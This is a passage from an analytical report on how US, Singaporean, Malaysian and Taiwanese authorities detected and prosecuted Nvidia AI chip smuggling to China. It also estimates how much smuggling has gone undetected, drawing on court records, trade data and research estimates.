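In Malaysia, customs officers can establish most of the offence by inspecting the shipment. Customs has to show what the chips are, where they originated and that nobody had a permit, but it doesn't have to name the buyer. Physical inspection is therefore the natural method, and officers can stop goods even if they never learn the real destination. But a seizure doesn't by itself identify the people who organised the shipment. A forwarding company can say that it relied on its customer's description, and the customer may be abroad.

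Singapore says it does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, so its police look for lies told in Singapore. Shanmugam even called the case "unrelated" to the possible evasion of American controls. When prosecutors brought the first charges, the minister could say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and that they had gone to Malaysia and perhaps further. The case could proceed without settling either point, because a false promise to Dell about the end user would be a crime wherever the servers ended up.

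The charges against Shi show how useful this is. If Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies, it was evidently not the end-user, and investigators could establish that from sales and bank records. They would still need the assurances given to the suppliers, and proof that the defendants already planned to resell the servers when they gave those assurances.

Fraud charges also treat the supplier as the victim, which may complicate the charges involving Super Micro. Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to get someone to act as they otherwise would not have. New York prosecutors allege that Super Micro's co-founder helped a different buyer deceive the company's compliance staff. A defence lawyer in Singapore could reasonably ask whether everybody at Super Micro believed what Li or Wei told them. The charges involving Dell and Asus don't have this difficulty.

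Taiwan's prosecutors have dealt with the same problem by charging the insiders. Breach of trust is, broadly, the offence of betraying a duty to look after someone else's interests. To prove it against Chang or the Super Micro employees, investigators have to find out what their employers' rules required and what each of them knew when the sale went through. They therefore examine approval records and inspection reports more than cargo. Prosecutors can likewise investigate the forgery charges without leaving Taiwan, by comparing a statement about leased space with the data centre's actual lease.

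The maximum penalties aren't proportional to the size of the schemes. Singapore's fraud charge carries up to 20 years, the same as conspiracy under the American export law, while prosecutors have requested no more than five years for the Taiwanese defendants. A sentence of at most five years is a weaker deterrent if a single server brings in hundreds of thousands of dollars in profit.

### Evidence from other governments

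Shanmugam told reporters in March 2025 that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". Singapore had asked the United States for documents from the suppliers, and Malaysia for information about where the servers went next. Malaysia was then checking whether anyone had broken its own laws. The servers in the Aperia charges date from November 2023 to February 2025, before Malaysia's permit rule existed, so sending them on would not have breached it. Malaysia has not published the result of its inquiry.

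Singapore says its request to the United States went badly. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Super Micro gave the police only limited cooperation. Police and government lawyers raised this with American officials on 7 July 2025, and from September they repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI to help get the company to cooperate. Garekar (2026) asked both agencies about the complaint for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its March announcement of the Super Micro charges.

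That announcement may partly explain the limited help. By September 2025 BIS had already asked for a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer in that case, and prosecutors may not have wanted another country's police questioning the company while they prepared charges against its co-founder. American law also restricts what prosecutors can share from a grand jury investigation. These reasons are weaker explanations for why the help was still limited in November 2026, eight months after the indictment.

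The two governments had also been investigating Megaspeed separately. Singapore began its inquiry in February 2025, but the ministry says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June, the day of the end-use check. This case was harder for Singapore than Aperia's because the suspected falsehood concerned where the servers went after Malaysia, which the police could not check from local records. American records might have changed the police's conclusion that there was too little evidence against Alice Huang, or might have confirmed that the declarations were true.

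Taiwan's prosecutors say their case began independently of the American investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raids 12 locations in its first formal crackdown*. There is no public sign that the two sides later exchanged evidence, though they have had a legal assistance agreement since 2002. American prosecutors would obviously want the Taiwanese files, since both cases involve Super Micro staff in Taiwan. The Taiwanese prosecutors had less need of help because the sale and the inspection took place in Taiwan, the 56 servers that customs stopped are still there, and Super Micro says it cooperated with the authorities.

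## Which methods opened cases and which ones proved them

The first signal is public in only one of the six American investigations: the anonymous email about Tommy Shad English's company. The evidence agents gathered later is much better documented. The table below compares the first signal and the later evidence in the American cases and the Taiwanese one. The last column rates how well the public record supports the "First signal" entry, not the strength of the prosecution's case. "Unknown" is a weaker entry than "Not disclosed", since an indictment may explain how a case began even if the news coverage doesn't.

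| Case | First signal | Evidence that confirmed it | Evidence of knowledge | Certainty about the first signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Unknown; perhaps the customs check of December 2024 or the failed enquiries in Singapore | Opened shipment, export records, payments from Hong Kong and China | Messages on the defendants' phones | Low, with two good candidates |
| Janford Realtor | Unknown | Payments from China, two shipments that authorities disrupted | Use of an alleged front company | None |
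| Operation Gatekeeper | Not disclosed; inquiry open before 10 May 2025, probably by February | Opened boxes, export filings, shipping and bank records | Hsu's plea, group chats, two witnesses | High that the May information came later; low on what came first |
| Super Micro | Unknown; BIS's request for a hold in August 2025 is the earliest sign of suspicion | Camera footage, photographs of dummies, Sun's plea | Encrypted messages, Sun's plea | Low |
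| Zheng, Kelly and English | Anonymous email to BIS, early 2024 | Order papers, the manufacturer's emails | WhatsApp group on Kelly's phone | High, though the sender is unknown |
| Earthmade | Unknown | Payments from Malaysia, a packing list, an email to a Malaysian official | Allegedly false end-user documents | None |
| Taiwan's 130 servers | Not disclosed; the customs stop is the likeliest | Stopped servers, inspection and lease records | Alleged concealment of the buyer's lack of space and Chinese funding | Low to moderate |

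Evidence of defendants' knowledge varies least from case to case. In four of the American cases it comes mainly from messages, supplemented by guilty pleas and witnesses. In the Earthmade and Taiwanese cases it consists largely of alleged lies to a supplier or an employer. Such lies help prosecutors because a defendant has to explain why he lied, whereas someone who merely shipped a server can say he trusted his customer. According to EconoTimes, Willy Sun allegedly answered government inspectors' questions in December 2025 while pretending to be an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

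The first signals are harder to identify, even where there are good candidates. In the ALX case, the export control officer in Singapore was checking a customer named on a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million. The BBC reports that ALX had given this name to its supplier, Super Micro. BIS may well have got the invoice from Super Micro. The company could have volunteered it, and so may have helped to open the case, or it could have handed it over when agents asked about an exporter they already suspected, which would mean the case had started earlier for some other reason.

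Gatekeeper may have begun as more than one inquiry. Two agents from different offices swore the Department of Justice complaints. Tyler Fox, who swore the one against Benlin Yuan, works from a BIS post in San Antonio, and Christopher O'Neill, who swore the one against Fanyue Gong, belongs to the New York field office. One inquiry could have started with Alan Hao Hsu in Texas and another with the warehouses around New York. Agents would have connected them on learning that Hsu's GPUs had gone to one of those warehouses in March 2025. Neither agent describes it this way, and BIS may have divided one case between two offices. But separate inquiries would explain how agents could already be investigating the scheme and still hear about 40 pallets only two days before the relabelling.

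### From first export to charges

The dates give some indirect evidence of when investigations began. The intervals in the next table start at the first alleged export, or at the nearest known date if that one is missing.

| Case | First alleged export | First known intervention | Charges | Export to intervention | Intervention to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Customs check, December 2024 | August 2025 | 26 months | 8 months |
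| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | Two disrupted shipments, date unknown | November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown; 13 months from export to charges |
| Operation Gatekeeper | November 2024 (Hsu) | Atlanta detention, February 2025 | Hsu by October 2025; Yuan and Gong by early December | 3 months | 8 to 10 months |
| Super Micro | Unknown; alleged scheme began about October 2023 | BIS hold, August 2025 | March 2026 | Up to 22 months | 7 months |
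| Zheng, Kelly and English | None; first order October 2023 | Airport stop, February 2026 | March 2026 | 28 months from the order | 1 month |
| Earthmade | 2023 | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; about 33 months or more from export to charges |
| Taiwan's 130 servers | Unknown | Customs stop, by May 2026 | August 2026 | Probably under a year | At least 3 months |

The starting point matters a great deal. In the Florida case, the Department of Justice dates the alleged conduct from September 2023, but the first two exports occurred between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Justice Department statements quoted in *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. Counting from the start of the alleged conduct rather than the first exports would therefore add about a year. Similarly, in Gatekeeper, agents stopped Hsu three months after his first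 export, but Fox dates the wider conspiracy around Fortune Global to at least November 2023, 15 months before the Atlanta detention.

In the Taiwan case, the first of the 74 B300 servers can't have reached China as much as a year before the raids of May 2026, because manufacturers began shipping that model only in the second half of 2025.

The ALX and Super Micro cases had the longest known delays before an intervention. In both, the goods supposedly went to buyers in countries where no licence was needed, so the destination would not have stopped a shipment. Hsu's first order travelled in much the same way and also got through.

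Charges came seven to ten months after the first known intervention in all three American cases where agents had goods to stop or hold and both dates are known. Agents presumably needed that time to collect bank records, approach witnesses and obtain messages. But the date of an indictment can also depend on where the suspects are. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Wally Liaw and Sun were due in court in Northern California on 20 March, the day after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Sun is a Taiwanese national, and prosecutors may have wanted to charge him while he was in the United States. If so, the seven-month gap in that case is a poor measure of how long it took to gather the evidence.

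The first publicly known step in a case may not be how it began. In the case against English, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, BIS received an anonymous email tip two years before officers stopped Kelly at the airport, even though the table alone makes it seem that the government did nothing for 28 months and then charged three people within five weeks. If the tip had stayed secret, the stop would have looked like the start of the case. An undisclosed tip could also have preceded the Atlanta detention, the hold on Super Micro's shipments or the ALX customs check.

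ALX allegedly began exporting in 2022, and its owners faced charges after 34 months, while the two schemes with first exports in late 2024 led to charges within 11 to 13 months. The shorter delays may reflect better enforcement, or only that prosecutors have not yet charged the slower cases from that period. A scheme that began in October 2024 can appear in the table only if prosecutors brought charges within about two years. The usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors could still charge somebody in 2029 over an export from late 2024.

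### People who talk and companies that screen

On one reading, private firms and insiders prompt investigations, and agents then prove the cases with records and searches. The email about English is the best evidence for this. Singapore's home affairs minister also said that an anonymous tip-off began the Aperia case. In Gatekeeper, the logistics company's representative and the employee in Sterling led agents to goods they would otherwise probably have missed, though the inquiry was already under way when the two became sources.

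One well-known precedent began in 2003, when an anonymous informant in South Africa told Commerce Department agents that Asher Karni, a businessman there, was buying American triggered spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan. These high-speed switches are used in medical machines but can also detonate nuclear weapons. The agents had the manufacturer disable the switches and let the shipment go ahead, which led them to the buyer. Much as in the New Jersey case, a person supplied the lead and agents used the goods to learn more. Generalising from the Karni case is risky, however, because the dramatic tip is one reason people remember it.

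There is better evidence of individuals reporting schemes than of companies doing so. Nobody has shown that a compliance department reported any of the charged schemes to BIS before the government began to investigate. Some of the screening even produced false reassurance. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025, but prosecutors say the machines on display were dummies. An agent relying on that record alone would have had less reason to open a case. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reported in October that US officials had also highlighted gaps in Nvidia's own checks.

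Some cases may still have begun with a company's report that was never made public. A supplier that reports a customer has commercial reasons to keep quiet about it, and BIS has reasons to protect a firm that may help again. But a supplier under scrutiny has reason to publicize its help. Super Micro took credit for the arrests of its former employees in Taiwan, so if it had alerted the American government to the dummies, its lawyers would probably have said so by now.

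### What the government can leave out

Alternatively, the government's own data analysis may open more cases than the court papers suggest, because prosecutors may leave it out to protect their sources. The main evidence is the Megaspeed inquiry, which the Departments of Commerce and Justice say began with "proactive monitoring" in 2024. That is consistent with what the two departments announced when they set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023, which was that it would use data analytics and intelligence to build investigations.

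If an affidavit doesn't mention a lead, that is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Fox and O'Neill each swore that their account omitted some of what they knew, and that they had drawn on information from other agencies. Both statements are standard wording, so they aren't a sign that these agents were hiding anything in particular.

Prosecutors can often keep a source secret even after filing charges. In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court recognised a privilege to withhold an informant's identity unless the defence needs it for a fair trial. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a summary in place of classified material. But prosecutors must notify the defendant if they plan to use evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance. Such a notice in the Houston or New York case would be good evidence for this reading.

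Leaving out a source is different from inventing another route to the evidence. In 2013 Reuters reported that a Drug Enforcement Administration unit gave agents leads from wiretaps, informants and phone records, and told them not to mention the unit in affidavits or testimony. Agents would then find the same evidence again by ordinary means. There is no sign of this in the chip cases, but the report showed that a federal affidavit can hide how an investigation really began.

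The public record is a biased sample because agents have more reason to hide some kinds of leads than others. The owner of a detained shipment usually learns about the detention, so agents gain little by hiding it later. They can also mention an anonymous email fairly safely if the text doesn't identify the sender. But they have good reason to hide a method of searching data, because smugglers could adapt to it. If, for illustration, agents disclosed half of their tips and a tenth of their leads from monitoring data, the one American tip on record would represent two cases, and the one American monitoring lead would represent ten.

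But these rates are invented, and the real gap may be narrower because agencies like to advertise their own initiative. The phrase "proactive monitoring" tells smugglers nothing useful, so the Justice Department could have used it in its announcements about ALX or Earthmade. In the ALX case, the department did cite a review of export records as evidence of the shipments, but it did not say that the review started the investigation.

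The delays are even harder to explain if the government had a strong system of data analysis, at least in the early years. ALX allegedly exported for 26 months before the customs check. The New York shipping company in Gatekeeper filed two months of "adapter" exports before agents are known to have searched for them. Probably nobody was looking at those filings closely enough, or they looked too ordinary to stand out. BIS may have noticed either company sooner and waited while agents identified the buyers, but that would explain a delay of a few weeks better than two years of shipments that the government considered a threat to national security.

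The two departments were also defending themselves in the Megaspeed statement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell had challenged Commerce's handling of restrictions on the company. The phrase "proactive monitoring" could even cover a call from a competitor or an employee, if monitoring includes reading incoming tips.

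Still, the statement gives a specific year, and it is unlikely to be invented because Congress could ask for the file. Data analysis probably opened the Megaspeed inquiry and may have opened one or two of the charged cases, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it opened most of them. The evidence for tips is stronger in the cases whose origins are known, but two anonymous messages in two countries are too few to establish what is typical.

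### Other cases and the press

A third possibility is that one investigation leads to another. Agents who seize a dealer's phone get the names of that dealer's suppliers, customers and rivals. The ALX and Earthmade cases may be an example. Both companies were in the San Gabriel Valley and allegedly shipped through Malaysia and Singapore at overlapping times, and the same US attorney's office is prosecuting both. Both also seem to have dealt in Super Micro servers. Agents seized the ALX phones in the summer of 2025, and Kovar reports that a grand jury indicted Greg Lui about 14 months later, on 29 September 2026. No public document connects the two companies, and the valley has many computer dealers, so this link is only plausible.

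The Justice Department's announcement of Lui's case also quotes an official of the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, whose involvement doesn't clearly fit either reading. The agency works for the Defense Department's inspector general and investigates military contract fraud and illegal technology transfers. It could have come across Earthmade while examining another company, or joined later because its agents know the subject.

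Gatekeeper could lead to further cases in the same way. The Wire China reports that investigators found five instances of Nvidia shipments going to the New York area for relabelling, and not all of the goods came from Hsu. If prosecutors charge someone else over those goods, the first lead will have been a document from Gatekeeper.

News reports can start investigations too. In 2012 Reuters reported that the Chinese company ZTE had sold Iran's largest telecoms company a surveillance system containing American technology. The Commerce Department then investigated, and ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017. None of the six chip investigations is known to have begun with a news report. But reporters and researchers were writing about Nvidia GPUs on the Chinese black market from 2023, and an agent could have followed up a company's name from an article without mentioning the article in an affidavit.

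## What the cases imply about undetected smuggling

Research groups estimate that smugglers brought several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs into China in 2024 and 2025. The six federal investigations cover only part of that trade. The share they cover depends on which figures in the charges count as smuggled goods, and on how well anyone can measure a trade that mostly goes undetected.

### What the charges add up to

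The largest dollar figures from each of the six investigations add up to about $3.2 billion. Super Micro accounts for $2.5 billion of this. The rest is more than $300 million for Greg Lui's company Earthmade, $170 million for Tommy Shad English's first order, $160 million for Alan Hao Hsu, $28.4 million for the 2023 invoice in the ALX case, and $3.9 million for Janford Realtor.

Much of that $3.2 billion may never have reached China. The Super Micro figure is what one Southeast Asian buyer spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors tie at least $510 million of it to shipments to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They evidently believe more went there, because the indictment alleges that the buyer's brokers diverted "most of the servers". *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI hardware research institute Epoch AI, includes that passage.

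The Department of Justice says Hsu's $160 million covers GPUs that he and others "exported and attempted to export". Epoch AI, citing his plea deal, counts only 1,776 GPUs as having reached China, about a quarter of the 7,032 he agreed to buy. At his average price, those 1,776 would be worth about $41 million. English's order should count as zero because the manufacturer never filled it.

After these corrections, the goods that allegedly reached China total about $880 million, and Super Micro and Earthmade account for more than 90% of that. Dennis's figure of $974 million for four cases is close, although it includes Hsu's failed exports and leaves out ALX.

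### Estimates from known cases and sellers

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The paper modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and smuggle them. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, order large numbers from server makers and smuggle a portion. CNAS ran the model many times, drawing new random values each time for uncertain quantities such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. The estimates for 2024 ranged from 10,000 smuggled chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

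CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave stock figures claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers may be advertising the same servers, or a broker may be offering servers he has not yet found.

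Epoch AI's later estimate uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed on 8-bit calculations divided by the H100's. An A100 counts as about 0.3 and a B200 as about 2.5.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure for allegations that may be wrong and increased it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. A simplified version of the calculation runs as follows:

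1. Take the midpoint of the range Epoch AI allows for the two largest cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, and the full figure for the others. This gives about 190,000.
2. Multiply by 0.8, the typical accuracy that Epoch AI assumes for the allegations. This gives about 152,000.
3. Divide by 0.25, the share of smuggling that it assumes has come to light. This gives about 610,000.

The full simulation has a median of 530,000. The assumed detection rate has the greatest effect on the result and the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), which may have little in common with chip smuggling. In the simplified version, raising the detection rate from 10 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate from 1.5 million to 190,000. Epoch AI gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10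 to 60 per cent in a footnote.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China, taken from press reports, by the number of chips each sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller described a single order for 2,000 chips. Epoch AI assumed that each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and its median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

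Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI compared its results with CNAS's for 2024 and with those of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, for 2025.

| Smuggled into China | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
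| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Two of the three estimates draw on the CNAS one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its range for sales per seller from CNAS. Erich Grunewald, who built the CNAS model with Tim Fist, also commented on Epoch AI's draft. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the other two estimates probably share the mistake.

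Press investigations of the resale market depend less on these assumptions. In July 2025 the Financial Times, relying on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge, reported that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI estimates that resellers charge 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, so the same goods would have cost about $500 million to $670 million at the source. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment shipped during the same three months. Servers from that scheme may therefore make up much of the Financial Times figure, and adding the two figures could count many of them twice.

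### Estimates from trade statistics

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on sellers' claims. Selling the chips is not illegal in China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

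Some of the $3.2 billion gap may have an innocent explanation. The two countries may differ in how they value the same goods or treat cargo that only passes through a Malaysian free zone. The imports could also include ordinary servers, or servers with the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that exporters could lawfully send to China for much of that period. But lawful exports should usually appear in Malaysia's records too, so the gap is more suspicious than the import figure alone.

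The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) values the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone. Servers that China imported through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which fits AI servers and is far too high for ordinary ones. China also recorded 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan recorded in exports to China. This gap is weaker evidence of smuggling. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they go next, so any Taiwanese server that reached China through a third country would widen the gap, whether or not it needed a licence.

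Some of the 2026 imports may also have been H200s with a US licence. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 of these chips had entered mainland China under the new policy by November. They would fill 5,000 servers worth perhaps $1.5 billion, which would explain only a small part of the $11 billion.

SemiAnalysis also reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs. If a server with eight H100s draws 10 kilowatts, the number would be closer to 1.2 million. Much of the underlying data is available only to paying customers. The figure also has no stated start or end date, so it can't be compared directly with estimates for 2024 and 2025.

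### Charged and estimated volumes in the same unit

The next table converts the charged cases to H100-equivalents. The low figure for Super Micro covers only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors tie to a few weeks in 2025, and the high figure assumes that everything the buyer ordered went to China. The Earthmade figure assumes that each server held eight H100s and sold for about $280,000, the price Lui allegedly paid in January 2024.

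| Case | Period | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 2024–2025 | 29,000 | 141,000 |
| Earthmade | 2023–2024 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Hsu and Hao Global | 2024–2025 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| ALX Solutions | 2022–2025 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 2024–2025 | 130 | 130 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | No exports | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 41,000 | 153,000 |

The charged cases cover between 6 and 23 per cent of the computing power smuggled in 2024 and 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate. The share could be as low as 3 per cent using the low total for the charged cases and the top of Epoch AI's range, or as high as 52 per cent using the high total and the bottom of the range. A few of the charged exports took place before 2024, but they are too small to change these shares much.

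The court papers tie far fewer chips to 2024 alone. Earthmade received $176 million from Malaysia between January and October, enough for about 5,000 GPUs. Super Micro's buyer spent nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June, enough for roughly 2,800 at the same price. Hsu's first order added 480. Together these are about 6 per cent of CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips. The true share is probably higher, because the buyer's purchases in the other quarters of 2024 are not public.

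The alleged Super Micro diversion amounted to about 29,000 H100-equivalents over roughly three weeks in late April and May 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that all smugglers together moved about 28,000 in an average three weeks that year. Either those weeks were highly unusual, this scheme was a large part of the whole trade, or the median is too low.

These percentages are also partly circular. Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from known cases and assumes that they make up about a quarter of the total, so finding that charged cases make up as much as 23 per cent mostly repeats that assumption. The Malaysian trade gap avoids this problem. Charged cases that allegedly involved shipments through Malaysia total about $370 million, or 12 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap. Even if half the gap has an innocent explanation, the charges cover less than a quarter of the rest.

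### Why caught schemes are not a fair sample

Undetected schemes may not resemble the detected ones, because a scheme with more shipments gives officers more chances to find it. If, for illustration, every shipment had a 2 per cent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that all of a scheme's *n* shipments get through would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance of at least one discovery would be 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. A scheme of 21 shipments, the minimum that prosecutors allege for ALX, would be found about 35 per cent of the time, and a scheme of three about 6 per cent of the time.

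If there were 100 schemes of each size, officers would find about 35 of the larger schemes and six of the smaller. The larger schemes would make up 85 per cent of the court cases but only half of all schemes. Anyone who took the court cases as typical would overestimate the average size of a scheme and underestimate the number of schemes.

In the same example, any one shipment had only a 2 per cent chance of discovery, but the schemes that officers found would account for 31 per cent of all planned shipments. The share of smuggling that comes to light can be much higher than the share that officers stop, because agents who catch a repeat offender can usually reconstruct the earlier shipments from records. Epoch AI makes this point in defence of its fairly high detection rate.

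The assumption of independence fails most clearly in Operation Gatekeeper. After finding one group of pallets, agents searched export filings, identified other companies and detained 85 more GPUs that they would otherwise probably have missed. If ten schemes of three shipments each used the same warehouse, and one discovery exposed them all, each would have a 45 per cent chance of detection instead of 6 per cent. The simple formula therefore understates the chance of detecting small schemes that share a network with others.

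The chance of discovery isn't the same for every shipment either. It is higher when officers are already watching the exporter or have learned to recognize false descriptions. The formula also accounts only for discovery through shipments. English's group is charged with no completed exports, so under the formula its chance of being caught would be zero, yet somebody emailed BIS about it. The risk of a tip probably depends more on how many people know about a scheme, and how many of them are unhappy about it, than on how often it ships goods.

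Independent research suggests that the court record misses small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million and averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It counted only chips named explicitly in the available documents and considers its totals almost certainly too low. Among the federal cases, only Janford Realtor is on a similar scale.

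Prosecutors narrow the sample further, because they don't charge everyone agents find. A case is more attractive to them if the sums are large, the suspects are within reach and the suspects' messages show what they knew. Cases can also stall for other reasons. Dozens of Commerce Department investigations into Nvidia exports "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to a CBS News investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Insiders blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and said investigators had begun passing cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). If there were dozens of open investigations, the government had detected far more suspected smuggling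 than it has charged, whatever the reason for the delay.

### Is enforcement working?

Officials present the cases as successes, with some justification. The Justice Department said Gatekeeper shut down a major network, with more than $50 million in goods and cash seized. By Epoch AI's count, three-quarters of the GPUs that Hsu agreed to buy never reached China. English's customers received nothing. FDD's *Senior Executive at Server Maker Indicted in Plot To Ship Nvidia Chips* (2026) calls the Super Micro case a major success for federal law enforcement, although it values the spring 2025 shipments at $150 million, compared with the Justice Department's figure of $510 million.

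High prices in China also suggest that the controls have some effect, since buyers would have no reason to pay up to twice the normal price for servers they could easily get lawfully. But the markup could also reflect strong demand, and supplies grew despite it. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at that time.

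The opposing view is that the cases expose a small part of a much larger trade. An opinion article in CyberScoop describes a "pervasive shadow network" across Southeast Asia. The best evidence for this view is the trade statistics, which don't depend on what investigators found. If SemiAnalysis is right about 2026, smuggling grew after prosecutors began to announce arrests, which further weakens the case for deterrence. Smuggling might have grown faster without the prosecutions, but nobody can measure that.

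These two views are largely compatible. Investigators can do good work on the schemes they find and still miss most of the others. On present evidence, they probably have missed most of them, or at least not charged anyone over them. The claim that they have caught only a tiny fraction is less well supported, because the Super Micro scheme alone may account for a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

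### Nvidia's position

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 1 December 2026 he admitted under oath to House investigators that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

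Huang still denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He also has "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers don't send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. But Nvidia sells mainly to computer makers, which sell to data centres and cloud companies, so large numbers of chips could reach China even if none of Nvidia's direct customers sent them there. Accounts of his testimony contain no estimate of how many have done so.

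Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips matters to the totals because the company, which has denied smuggling, accounts for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and in an audit in late 2025 Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. But two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Huang told senators that Nvidia first grew suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Even so, he believes Megaspeed did not divert chips.

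If Nvidia is right about Megaspeed, removing the company from the simplified calculation above lowers the result from about 610,000 to 430,000, which is still far more smuggling than prosecutors have charged. Grunewald cites a separate report by The Information that could raise the total. According to two people who know the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, she helped arrange deals in which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of those chips were Megaspeed's.

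Nvidia could help establish how many chips are smuggled. Jensen Huang said that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, partly by locating its chips. If Nvidia published a count of the chips it had sold for use in Southeast Asia and could no longer locate, that would be better evidence than the existing estimates, though some of the missing chips might be switched off.

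### What BIS can afford to investigate

In mid-2025 BIS had an annual budget of $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it by 64 per cent, to $313 million, for the following fiscal year. According to CNAS, only about $55 million a year went to enforcement, which had to cover every kind of controlled export. The servers that Super Micro's buyer allegedly diverted in three weeks were worth nine times that amount. CNAS also found that the enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though BIS had taken on new controls on Russia and on AI chips in 2022. BIS has also been losing staff since the start of 2025.

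These limits make the number of prosecutions a poor measure of smuggling. An agency that can run only a few large investigations at a time will produce only a few large cases, whether smugglers are moving 50,000 chips a year or 500,000. More funding for the agency would probably lead to more cases even if smuggling declined.

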